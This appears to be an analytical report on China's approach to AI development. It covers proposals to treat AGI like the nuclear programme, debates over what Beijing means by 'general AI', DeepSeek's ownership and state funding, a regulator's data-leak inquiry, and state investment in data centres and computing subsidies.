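At least one well-placed scientist, Zhu Songchun, has asked by name for the approach China used in its nuclear and missile programmes. Zhu directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) and spent years at the University of California, Los Angeles. In March 2023 Zhu submitted a proposal on artificial general intelligence (AGI) to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body that meets every spring alongside the national legislature. AGI usually means AI that can match people at nearly all mental tasks.

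Zhu compared AGI's influence to that of an atomic bomb in information technology, and asked China to raise AGI development to the level of "Two Bombs, One Satellite". ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’* translates Zhu's proposal for the state to plan clusters of research, industry and investment funds, under domestic control and covering the whole chain of development. Zhu cited Microsoft's investment of billions of dollars in OpenAI, more than $2 billion of American investment in university laboratories, and a gap between the United States and China that might keep widening.

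This was an attempt at securitization, presenting a rival's lead as the threat and the bomb as the precedent for an exceptional response. But the published account is less drastic than the slogan. It mentions no supreme command, deadline or power to take people or machines from other organisations.

Other delegates made different proposals. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity company 360, suggested pairing large technology companies with research institutions to create a Chinese "Microsoft + OpenAI", along with national open-source projects. Liu Qingfeng, president of the partly state-owned speech technology firm iFlytek, asked for a public computing platform and for research partnerships built around leading companies. These proposals suited the delegates' own organisations, as did the call for a national programme from the head of a state-backed institute.

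BIGAI already had considerable state support. The city of Beijing and the science and education ministries backed its creation in 2020, with Peking and Tsinghua universities as partners. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that BIGAI had recruited about 30 leading scientists educated at top American and British universities, several of them trained under US government programmes. The weapons programmes similarly depended on people who had studied abroad.

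BIGAI pursued an approach it calls "small data, big task", which draws on research into the brain and cognition to try to get broad abilities out of limited data. It deliberately avoided the large language models behind ChatGPT, which learn from enormous quantities of text and need a great deal of computing power. Its best-known creation is Tong Tong, a simulated child. Zhu says in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* that Tong Tong began in one small room with toys on a table, moved to an apartment with a simulated family, then to a kindergarten and a whole town, and faced harder problems at each stage.

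Zhu also had a strategic reason. In an interview that CSET's *Song-Chun Zhu* summarises, he complained that Americans had persuaded the world that nobody could compete without huge amounts of data, computing power and chips, which discouraged investors elsewhere and drew capital to the United States. Looking for another route made sense for a country short of advanced chips, and the argument also suited Zhu's institute, which had already chosen one.

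The proposal did not lead to a national programme, although its subject became more prominent. In spring 2023 the Politburo called for the development of "general" AI. That May the city of Beijing issued measures to pool computing power, open up training data, fund research on large models and explore new paths to general AI, including brain-inspired ones. Zhu's lobbying may have contributed to this attention, but the field's widespread interest in ChatGPT is enough to explain it.

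The central ministries offered little support. The industry ministry included general AI in a funding round alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots, for projects that aimed at data centres with 1,024 processors, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. Earlier, a much-promoted national "AI megaproject" had spread about $300 million over dozens of small research projects. In early 2025 ChinaTalk concluded that Xi talked in the abstract about mobilisation in the style of Two Bombs, One Satellite but had not turned this into a concerted push for AGI.

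State support for Zhu's kind of research continued. A later CSET report describes a project in Wuhan that tests agents which learn by interacting with their surroundings. The project grew out of a 2021 partnership between a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute, Huawei and a local development zone, and its backers plan to extend it nationwide. But the Chinese models near the frontier in 2026 are large language models made by companies.

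Giving BIGAI the priority that the Lanzhou plant once had would have been very risky, because no other country had succeeded with "small data, big task", whereas enriched uranium had already been proven abroad by 1961.

### One Chinese term with two meanings

Much of the argument over what Beijing wants from AI is about the meaning of the phrase 通用人工智能. It can mean AGI, or it can mean "general-purpose AI", software that handles many kinds of task rather than only recognising faces or playing Go. A Chinese official who promotes it may want a machine with human-level intelligence or just better chatbots.

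Johnson argues that AGI is a top-priority project in China, and that it moved from a distant research goal in the 2017 plan, through local programmes, to a national aim by 2025. The evidence includes BIGAI, the city of Beijing's measures and a Shanghai notice of April 2025 that divides general AI into subfields such as embodied and brain-inspired intelligence. Johnson also argues that the party can want both AGI and widespread use of AI, because using AI throughout the economy brings growth and legitimacy, while breakthroughs at the frontier bring independence from foreign technology. Johnson therefore rejects the common inference that a government so interested in applications cannot be serious about AGI.

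*Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) reviews many of the same documents and reaches the opposite conclusion. The 2017 plan uses the term AGI once, in passing. The AI+ plan does not refer directly to AGI, and neither did Xi at the April 2025 study session. The city of Beijing's measures use "general AI" almost interchangeably with "AI". CSET's translators prefer to translate the Chinese term as "general purpose AI", because Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable system, not one that resembles human cognition.

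The wording of the documents supports Chan's reading better than Johnson's, which has to read AGI into several texts that never mention it, including Xi's speech to a 2018 Politburo session on AI. But the official explanation of the term is more ambitious than "general-purpose AI" suggests. After the Politburo used it in 2023, an article in the party newspaper People's Daily explained that general AI is "also known as strong AI" and can generalise and solve new problems creatively, much as a person does. According to ChinaTalk, the article also said the technology was at an early stage.

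Chinese officials seem to have had something like human-level ability in mind, at least as a distant prospect. But their texts did not express the belief, common in Silicon Valley and Washington, that AI will soon improve itself rapidly and give the first country to reach that point a lasting advantage. Chan suggests several reasons. Many people in China doubt that today's methods lead to AGI. Others expect China to catch up quickly even if the Americans arrive first. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, argued in early 2026 that Chinese teams can rapidly copy and sometimes surpass a technique once someone has shown that it works. Policymakers also seem to regard AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which nobody "won".

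This may be changing. In November 2026 an essay in Qiushi, the party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay shows that the idea of explosive progress has reached authoritative party publications, though fearing a loss of control is different from planning to reach an intelligence explosion first.

Chinese company leaders have spoken much more openly about AGI than the government has. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "our destination is AGI", and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has described a path beyond AGI to self-improving superintelligence. Johnson cites Wu as a sign of the state's direction. Chan finds the contrast between the companies and the government puzzling, though it is less puzzling if the government just wants the useful products of the companies' ambition. Zhu dismisses most company talk of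 AGI as a way to raise funds.

Because official statements are so ambiguous, Chan also looks for three things Beijing would do if it were sprinting towards AGI: rush to import as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as possible, take over the data centres of companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and steer developers towards closed models to protect China's advantage. In February 2026 Chan saw none of these.

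The chip test is the weakest, because a government racing to develop frontier AI might still limit chip imports to help domestic chipmakers if it feared an American cut-off. The test of closed models is better, and there has been more time to see whether it fails. In July 2026 Reuters reported that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. Moonshot nevertheless released the weights of Kimi K3 that summer without visible scrutiny, and those of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

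Ó hÉigeartaigh agrees with Chan in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (September 2025). The article contrasts American companies' pursuit of superintelligence with China's longer-term development goals, and cites Chinese steps on AI governance and interest in cooperating on risks. Those steps are weaker evidence than Chan's, because a country can regulate chatbots and attend safety conferences while it builds something else in private.

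Even if Johnson is right that China is pursuing AGI, its method differs greatly from the one that produced the bomb. Johnson describes a state that builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, while firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn breakthroughs into products at scale.

### What a hidden project would look like

All of this rests on public evidence, but the nuclear and missile programmes were secret. Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that an earlier paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, gave no insight into China's defence sector. In that sector, the state still uses something like the old model. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the top leadership directly oversaw the 995 programme, a crash effort to develop weapons such as anti-ship ballistic missiles and stealth fighters.

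Public information about the civilian side is also incomplete. According to Cheung, the Central Science and Technology Commission has approved several major national projects, but officials have announced only one, on deep-earth and mineral research. The commission also has special groups whose members and subjects are undisclosed. One of these undisclosed projects or groups could deal with AI, but their secrecy is not evidence that any does.

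People in the armed forces have thought about AGI in its stronger sense. In January 2025 the PLA's newspaper published an article on it by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defense University. They used the English abbreviation "AGI" throughout, which avoids the ambiguity of the Chinese term. They argued that AGI would disrupt warfare far more than earlier technologies and might escape human control. Hu designed the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system, so this was not a fringe opinion. Still, an article in an open newspaper shows only that officers discuss the subject.

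Irene Zhang of ChinaTalk makes the fullest case that a secret project is plausible. China has hidden strategic programmes before, including whole industrial cities in the interior. A model would be easier to hide than a factory, because satellite images of a data centre do not show which chips are inside or how much they are used. No outsider has a reliable figure for China's total AI computing power.

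People would be much harder to hide, because China has a limited number of leading AI researchers, and many of them know one another and have worked abroad. Outsiders would probably notice if a large group stopped publishing and left their companies. Zhang therefore imagines the state absorbing part of an existing company and leaving the rest as cover. The weapons programmes had less of this problem, because the state assigned scientists to their posts.

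In the same article, Zhang and three colleagues estimated how likely Beijing would be to keep the best model for itself when a Chinese company matched Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Their estimates were 10, 15, 20 and 45 percent, and Zhang's was the highest. The sceptics argued that private companies had already produced excellent models, so the party had little reason to think state control would produce better ones.

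### The merger that "AI 2027" predicted

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a well-known forecast published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which China creates a central AI project. In the scenario, China's leader is alarmed at falling behind and begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026. Companies must immediately share what they know, and over the following year the best researchers merge into a single collective under the leading firm. They work in a guarded zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with almost half of China's AI computing power and more than 80 percent of its new chips.

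Such a project would share nearly every feature of the weapons programmes, but none had become public by early December 2026. There was no known merger of the leading laboratories, no shared national training run and no central zone at Tianwan. Moonshot, Z.ai and others kept releasing rival models under their own names. When Global Times called Kimi K3 one member of the "China team" in August (Chen and Gu, 2026, *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*), it was praising a private company's product in patriotic language.

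Traders on Manifold's prediction market *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* at one point put the chance that the party would nationalise AI research by late 2026 at 9 percent. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the full merger is not due until mid-2027, but the decision to nationalise and the creation of the zone are overdue.

China's decision could come later than AI 2027 predicted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own forecasts, found that measurable AI progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the predicted speed. At that pace, the decision would move from mid-2026 to early 2027.

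But the reason for nationalising has also weakened. In the scenario, China's leaders nationalise because Chinese companies, short of chips and government support, cannot keep up on their own. In December 2026, the real companies were about three months behind the best public American models without having merged.

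## DeepSeek and the other private labs: ownership, capital and state guidance

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls the company, although state investors supplied more than a quarter of the 105.5 billion yuan (about $16 billion) it raised in October 2026. The state does not own the other leading developers outright either, though some have many state shareholders. Officials influence all of them, mostly using methods they first applied to other technology companies.

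### The campaign of 2020–22

Chinese founders learned in late 2020 how much the state could take from a company without nationalising it. Days after Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech, they stopped the listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, shortly before trading was due to begin. Singer and Sheehan list the measures that followed: a $2.8 billion fine on Alibaba for monopolistic practices, an investigation of the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed in the United States, and state entities taking board seats at some firms. Ma largely disappeared from public view and gave up control of Ant in 2023.

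The companies stayed private, and most of them recovered. But a founder who remembers this period has good reason to follow an official suggestion even if no law requires it, so the milder forms of guidance are more effective than they appear.

### What the state gives and what it gets

The science ministry designated its first national AI platforms in November 2017, and the press called the chosen companies the "AI national team". Baidu was to work on self-driving cars, Alibaba on managing cities, Tencent on medical imaging and iFlytek on speech. By 2019 the team had 15 members. The title gave a company prestige and an advantage in seeking contracts and data from local governments. In return, the company was supposed to open its tools to smaller firms and develop its assigned field.

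Membership of the team offered little protection. The tutoring company TAL Education joined in 2019, two years before the government devastated its industry. The list was also a poor guide to which companies would matter later. Of the seven developers that have since come closest to the frontier, only Alibaba and Tencent were on it, partly because DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not exist yet.

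Party committees are much more common than national titles. The party's constitution requires any organisation with three or more full party members to form a party branch. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board takes them. In a private company, it has a weaker formal role, which is to promote party policy, check that the firm obeys the law and organise the party members on the staff. The committee gives the party a source of information inside the firm, and it gives the firm contacts with officials and a way to show loyalty. Outsiders know little about what these committees do in AI laboratories, so a laboratory having one is poor evidence that the party runs its research.

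Special state shares, often called "golden shares", are small stakes that carry unusual rights. In 2021 a state company with ties to the internet regulator bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. A fund linked to the same regulator later took 1 percent of an Alibaba media subsidiary. Such a share gives the state a say over content and early knowledge of the firm's plans, while the company can hope for easier dealings with the regulator that licenses it. Officials designed the arrangement for news and video platforms, and it is less obviously useful for directing model training.

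State investment funds give companies money and signal official approval. Chinese governments created an average of 238 venture capital funds a year between 2013 and 2018, according to Singer and Sheehan, and these funds invested in inland regions that private investors neglected. A city that invests in a company usually wants it to open a local office and hire local people. The central government has wider aims for the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which it set up in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan. State funds also invest for profit, so buying shares is not by itself evidence of a political purpose.

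Meetings with leaders require almost nothing from the state. A founder who has sat in front of Xi Jinping on national television can expect more help from lower officials, while the leadership hears about the technology directly and shows other businesses which kinds of company it currently favours. On 17 February 2025 Xi met a group of private entrepreneurs that included Liang and, to general surprise, Jack Ma, whose presence was a sign that the campaign against internet companies was over.

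Officials can also tell a company informally what they would like it to do, a practice known in China as "window guidance". The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that, after the success of R1, the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. After repeated failed training runs, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run the finished model. If the report is right, the request was enough to make DeepSeek try inferior chips, but the company could stop using them for training when they did not work. The travel restrictions on some of its staff also seem to have been informal instructions.

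Informal instructions suit officials because they need not publish or defend a rule, and they can quietly let an instruction lapse. A company that complies earns goodwill and avoids a formal order. Outsiders have very little evidence of these instructions, since they hear of one only when someone talks to a journalist.

### DeepSeek before its first outside investors

Liang founded DeepSeek in 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used computer models to trade shares. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the American controls of October 2022. Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, writes that the hedge fund funded the laboratory entirely from its own balance sheet and that DeepSeek took no outside venture capital until 2026.

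The state had therefore not chosen DeepSeek as a champion. The company was not in the AI national team, and the state had not bought shares in it. Singer and Sheehan write that China's leaders were apparently surprised by their developers' success. In the bomb programme, by contrast, the leadership first decided what it wanted, then assembled the people and factories.

Official attention began slightly before the world noticed R1. Liang attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1 and a week before the crash in Nvidia's shares. Someone in the government must already have been impressed, probably by V3, the model DeepSeek had published in December. Official attention increased greatly after the crash, as local governments hurried to install DeepSeek's models and the armed forces began to use them.

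For more than a year after that, the state owned no part of DeepSeek. If the government had regarded the company as the core of a weapons programme, it would hardly have left it dependent on a hedge fund's profits.

### The money raised in 2026

DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan in June 2026. Liang personally put in about 20 billion, Tencent about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion, according to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. The National AI Industry Investment Fund contributed about 0.98 billion, roughly 2 percent of the total.

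Some reports confused this AI fund with the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, a much older state semiconductor fund known as the "Big Fund". Rumours in the spring said the Big Fund would lead the June round, but it did not, and Liang was the largest investor (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). The company register lists the AI fund, not the Big Fund, as a new direct shareholder in July, with about 0.28 percent (东方财富网, 2026, *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股*). The confusion is understandable because the third phase of the Big Fund was one of the AI fund's founding investors. The Big Fund may therefore have an indirect interest in DeepSeek.

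The October round was twice as large and brought in many more state investors. The Information reported the details in *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, and the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi relayed them in *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). State investors supplied about 27 percent of the 105.5 billion yuan. They included the telephone companies China Mobile and China Telecom, the investment banks CICC and CITIC Securities, and the insurer China Life. The AI fund put in another 1 billion yuan. Tencent and CATL were again the largest outside investors, with about 10 billion each.

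Across the two rounds, the state supplied roughly 1 billion yuan in June and 28.5 billion in October, or about 19 percent of the 156.5 billion total. Excluding Liang's own 20 billion, the state's share of the outside money was about 22 percent.

It is not clear why the state's part grew so much in four months. DeepSeek needed more money than it had planned because the price of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan while the company was raising funds. It also wanted reserves in case the AI boom ended, and doubled its fundraising target partway through. State-owned companies are among the few Chinese investors that can invest several billion yuan at once. China Mobile and China Telecom also sell cloud computing, so they had a commercial reason to seek ties with a popular model developer. The government may also have encouraged them to invest,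 but these motives would have been enough without its encouragement.

### Nineteen percent of the money, 5 percent of the company

State investors supplied 27 percent of the money DeepSeek raised in October but received about 4.7 percent of the company, because its existing owners kept most of the shares. The round valued DeepSeek at about 615.5 billion yuan, including the new money. The investors paid 105.5 billion yuan for about 17.4 percent of the company, and state investors received about 27 percent of that stake. The AI fund's shares from June bring the total to about 5 percent.

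The register allows a check on this. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) lists what every October investor contributed. The plainly state-controlled investors, together with the AI fund, contributed just under 26 percent of the round. Adding a fund linked to the state-backed chipmaker SMIC brings the total to 27 percent, which is probably how The Information reached that figure. The true state interest may be somewhat higher, because private investment funds often hold money from state bodies.

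Ownership differs from control. The table lists the registered owners after the change of 17 November 2026, with percentages from 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026).

| Registered owner | Share | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en | 49.70% | A partnership that Liang controls and mostly owns |
| Liang Wenfeng | 25.60% | Direct holding |
| Hangzhou Chengyan | 17.27% | A partnership for the October investors, run by Liang's company |
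| Hangzhou Chengli | 7.04% | A partnership for the June investors, run by Liang's company |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 0.39% | The central state's AI fund, holding shares directly |

In a Chinese limited partnership, the managing partner makes the decisions and the limited partners are entitled to returns. Liang owns 99 percent of Hangzhou Chengce, the small company that is the managing partner of both investor partnerships. In November, Chengce's share of the October partnership fell from 83.33 percent to 0.0001 percent as 31 outside investors came in. Chengce remained the managing partner, so it still casts the partnership's votes in DeepSeek. Despite its billions, China Mobile has no more say in those votes than the social media company Xiaohongshu.

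IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) puts Liang's combined direct and indirect holding at 67.42 percent. Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes for a merger, a dissolution or a change to a company's articles. Liang's holding is slightly above that threshold, but Liang controls a much larger share of the votes, because the only registered stake outside Liang's control is the AI fund's 0.39 percent.

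The AI fund was reportedly the only June investor to buy shares directly and keep its votes. The others had to give up their votes and hold their shares for five years unless DeepSeek went public sooner. The fund's stake is about the size of a golden share, but the reports mention ordinary voting rights, not a veto or a board seat. The stake is probably useful to the fund as a source of information, because Chinese law allows any shareholder in this type of company to ask to see the accounts. It may also help DeepSeek, which can point to a central state fund among its owners when it deals with other officials.

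The bargaining over the October round also suggests that the company was in a strong position. According to 杨, investors who asked for better terms were mostly told that there was nothing to negotiate, and received little information about the business. DeepSeek vetted the investors behind the funds and rejected at least one. One state investor stayed out because its own rules barred it from investing through such a partnership, but the others accepted. In 2026 state companies competed for shares without votes, whereas the bomb programme could requisition what it needed from other state bodies.

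### Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba

Z.ai has much closer ties to the state than DeepSeek had before October. It began at Tsinghua University, a state institution, and investors linked to the city of Beijing backed it early. In March 2025, soon after DeepSeek became famous, state investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested a total of about 1.8 billion yuan in Z.ai. Shanghai investors followed in the summer. These cities were competing for a promising company, so their money is better evidence of local industrial policy than of a central government plan. Z.ai then listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, which gave it access to many more private shareholders. By June its market value was about $95 billion, more than DeepSeek's at the time.

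Private investors funded Moonshot's growth. Alibaba bought about 36 percent of the company for roughly $800 million in early 2024, and venture capital firms supplied much of the rest of its early funding. Alibaba's stake put a larger private company in a position to exert the kind of influence one might expect from the state.

Alibaba is listed in New York and Hong Kong, and pays for its Qwen models from its shopping and cloud businesses. In February 2025 it announced plans to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. The National AI Industry Investment Fund started with about 60 billion yuan for the whole industry. Even allowing for other state funds and subsidised computing power, the state is therefore unlikely to pay most of the cost of China's frontier models.

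Ownership varies a good deal among the leading developers. Z.ai comes closest to mixed ownership, in which private founders share a company with state investors who may have some influence. The state has a financial stake in DeepSeek but almost no votes, and it holds a special share in one of Alibaba's media subsidiaries.

### The September 2026 inquiry

China's internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek while the company was raising its October funding. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported in September that the Cyberspace Administration of China was examining whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed sensitive user data to Anthropic, an American competitor.

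The inquiry followed a 154-page report that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published on 10 September. Anthropic accused several Chinese laboratories of distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. It also alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot had fed Claude conversations between their own chatbots and users. *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims* (Dellinger, 2026) reports more than 23 million user inputs from Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million from DeepSeek in 14 days in July. Some contained names, email addresses and company data, and some came from users with ties to governments. Anthropic competes with both companies, so it has an interest in the accusation, but the regulator evidently took it seriously.

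Officials visited both companies' offices and questioned executives and staff, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's summary of press reports, *媒體：中國調查深度求索與月之暗面數據安全問題* (2026). The officials reportedly feared that military, police and corporate data had reached the United States. Stan (2026) notes in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that the regulator was not focusing on Alibaba, although Anthropic had described a larger distillation campaign there. This suggests that officials objected to Chinese data leaving the country rather than to the copying of an American model.

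Dellinger suspects the inquiry was also a gesture to the United States before Xi's meeting with President Trump that month. The timing fits, but a leak of police and military data would have worried the regulator regardless of the meeting.

The episode fits poorly with the idea that the state commands the laboratories, and it contrasts sharply with how closely Zhou Enlai guarded the nuclear programme's secrets. Two days before Anthropic's report, American law enforcement and intelligence agencies had said that six Chinese companies were distilling American models on a large scale, possibly with the Chinese government's knowledge. Some part of the government may have known, but if the allegations are right, the agency responsible for data security failed to stop two of the country's best-known laboratories from sending millions of conversations to a foreign company, and acted only after that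 company complained in public.

The inquiry did not deter state investors either. They supplied their 28.5 billion yuan the following month, which suggests they did not expect the regulator to ruin the company.

### Do the developers answer to Beijing?

Two committees of the US House of Representatives, the Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China, take a much harsher view of these companies. In a joint report of November 2026, they wrote of Chinese developers that "increasingly, those developers answer to Beijing". They argue that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power let the companies sustain heavy losses while offering models at prices that American developers struggle to match.

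In an April 2025 report, the House Select Committee on China (2025) called DeepSeek a serious threat to national security and described its links to Chinese government interests as "significant". CyberScoop lists two of these links: DeepSeek belongs to a state-sponsored innovation district in Hangzhou, and it has ties to Zhejiang Lab, a state-linked research institute. These are weak grounds for calling a company an arm of the state, because thousands of Chinese firms are in development zones and many work with public institutes. The committee also alleged that Liang controlled DeepSeek together with High-Flyer (Claims Journal, 2025). The register of November 2026 supports the claim about Liang, but High-Flyer is not among the five registered owners.

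The committees' financial argument has become stronger since then. DeepSeek had no state shareholders in April 2025, but by November 2026 state investors had put in nearly 30 billion yuan. However, those investors received almost no voting rights, and competition among the companies would push prices down whoever their shareholders were.

The committees' claim that the companies "answer to Beijing" is stronger if it means that they cannot refuse a determined government. Liang's votes protect DeepSeek's management from other shareholders, but not from regulators, who can question its executives or keep its products off the market. China's intelligence law also obliges organisations to assist state intelligence work. Jack Ma had firm control of Ant until the state turned against him. A developer in this position can still decide for itself what to train and whom to hire, as DeepSeek apparently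 does most of the time, whereas the scientists at Base 221 could not choose their projects or their staff.

DeepSeek may soon depend more directly on official approval. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, reports that DeepSeek has asked CITIC Securities, one of its new state investors, to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, aiming to apply by the end of 2026 and begin trading in 2027. The exchange and the securities regulator would both have to agree. Until they do, officials will have the same leverage over Liang that they had over Ma in 2020, without the state needing any more shares in the company.

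## Computing power and chips: what the state pays for

The Chinese state puts much more money into data centres and chip factories than into the companies that train AI models. It builds infrastructure, subsidises rents and electricity, and runs investment funds. It increasingly expects recipients to use Chinese chips. One part of this effort, a secret programme to build the most advanced chipmaking machines, closely resembles China's programme to build the bomb.

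### Data centres for the whole country

In February 2022 the government launched "East Data, West Computing", a programme to move computing work from the crowded coast to inland regions with cheap land and electricity. Planners chose eight hub regions and ten clusters of data centres within them. According to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026), the hubs held more than 80 percent of the country's AI computing capacity in March 2026. The hubs include the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, so this figure does not show that the work has moved west.

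The programme has succeeded more visibly in Inner Mongolia. Wind and solar power there costs about 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, cold air cools the machines for nearly ten months a year, and signals reach Beijing within five milliseconds. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) reports that 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had set up in the region by mid-2026, with a combined investment of more than 200 billion yuan. The companies paid for much of the construction, while the state chose the location.

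The government now plans to spend much more. In June 2026 Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* described a draft plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of connected data centres. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, was drafting it with other agencies. China Mobile, China Telecom and other state firms would run most of the centres. The money would come mainly from government bonds and state industrial funds, and the rest from bank loans and private capital. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the discussions were at an early stage and the details could change.

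In public, the NDRC gives a larger figure and a different account of who will pay. In July its spokesperson forecast 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030, mainly from enterprises, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). Another official said market forces would play a decisive role, China Daily reported. Both accounts could be true. The larger total may include the data centres of companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which the draft plan leaves out, and state-owned China Mobile also counts as an enterprise.

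China Mobile, a state company, plans to buy more than 100 billion yuan of AI computing infrastructure in 2027, as Li reports in *China Mobile's US$75 billion 2027 procurement plan signals a seismic shift* (2026). That would equal more than a quarter of the draft plan's annual cost, which would be 400 billion yuan if the spending were spread evenly.

The state can borrow on this scale. It sold 1.3 trillion yuan of ultra-long special treasury bonds in 2026 and, according to Xinhua's *China raises 1.3 trillion yuan via ultra-long special treasury bonds issuance* (2026), allotted 800 billion of it to "major national strategies" and security projects. It is unclear how much of that went to AI. If these bonds paid for the whole draft plan, data centres would take half of the 800 billion every year, leaving less for the other projects.

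### Why many centres stood idle

An earlier boom in data centre construction had gone badly. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that more than 500 data centre projects had been announced in China in 2023 and 2024, and cited Chinese press estimates that up to 80 percent of the new capacity was unused. Many of the centres were in remote places that suited training models, for which a short connection delay hardly matters. But demand was growing faster for running finished models, which customers prefer to have done nearby.

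Local politics made the problem worse. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that Chinese subsidies often go to whole sectors rather than chosen firms, and that 80 percent of the competition for government support takes place at the local level. A city's leaders can gain from opening a data centre even if it attracts few customers, because building it adds to local growth and shows loyalty to a national priority. In July 2025 Xi Jinping publicly asked whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles, which suggests that the central government was not deciding where the data centres went.

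Demand has since risen. Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026) puts China's use of AI models in March 2026 at more than 140 trillion tokens a day, over 1,000 times the level two years earlier. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that models process.) But more demand does not help a centre with the wrong chips or a poor connection. Zhao Haijun, co-chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has warned that the rush to add capacity could leave more centres idle, and compared it to building highways ahead of the traffic.

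Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in DigiChina's forum that American chip controls are pushing China to get more out of the hardware it already has. The new five-year plan therefore calls for a national network that pools computing power and sends each job to a suitable centre. By March 2026 a national platform could monitor and dispatch about 72 percent of AI computing capacity, according to CGTN. Dispatching jobs this way is closer to central allocation than any subsidy is, but the platform is also a marketplace. Xinhua reports that it has more than 10,000 business users and over 200 service providers, which suggests that customers choose and pay for what they need.

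Spare machines pooled across distant cities are also a poor substitute for one large cluster, because training a large model requires thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

### A computing voucher in Shanghai

Computing vouchers subsidise the customer instead of the builder. In July 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of vouchers that would cover up to 30 percent of the cost of renting AI computing power, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025).

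By March 2026 Shanghai was setting aside 1 billion yuan a year for the subsidy and had simplified the procedure (GMT8 Press, 2026). A firm finds computing power through the city's scheduling platform, which brings together different types of chips from across Shanghai. It uses the machines first, pays afterwards, and receives the subsidy without applying. Chinese cities provide several kinds of business support without an application to save small firms paperwork.

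In July 2026 Shanghai added a scheme for manufacturing that offers each company up to 40 million yuan in subsidies for renting computing power to develop industrial models and AI agents (Yicai Global, 2026). If the 30 percent rate applied there too, a company would have to spend about 133 million yuan on rent to reach the cap.

Other places are more generous. Shenzhen offers 500 million yuan a year and covers up to half the rent for computing power, or 60 percent for start-ups, according to News Minimalist's *Chinese cities launch subsidies to enhance access to AI computing power*. Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies* reports that some local schemes cover up to 80 percent for small companies.

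These sums help small firms and universities but make little difference at the frontier. At a subsidy rate of 30 percent, Shanghai's billion yuan supports about 3.3 billion yuan of rentals a year, while Alibaba plans to invest an average of roughly 127 billion yuan a year.

Vouchers also do not increase the supply of chips. When cities first offered them, Alibaba's cloud business was keeping most of its advanced processors for other parts of Alibaba. Charlie Chai, an analyst quoted in OODA Loop's *China offers AI computing vouchers to its underpowered start-ups*, said the vouchers would lower the cost barrier but not relieve the scarcity. In a shortage, the owners of the machines can charge more, so part of the subsidy may go to them.

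### The chip fund and the AI fund

The state's largest technology fund, known as the Big Fund, buys shares in chip factories and in the companies that supply their equipment and materials. In May 2024 the Finance Ministry, the big state banks and other state investors set up its third phase with 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion), more than the first two phases combined. That is nearly six times the 60 billion yuan of the National AI Industry Investment Fund, which owns a small stake in DeepSeek.

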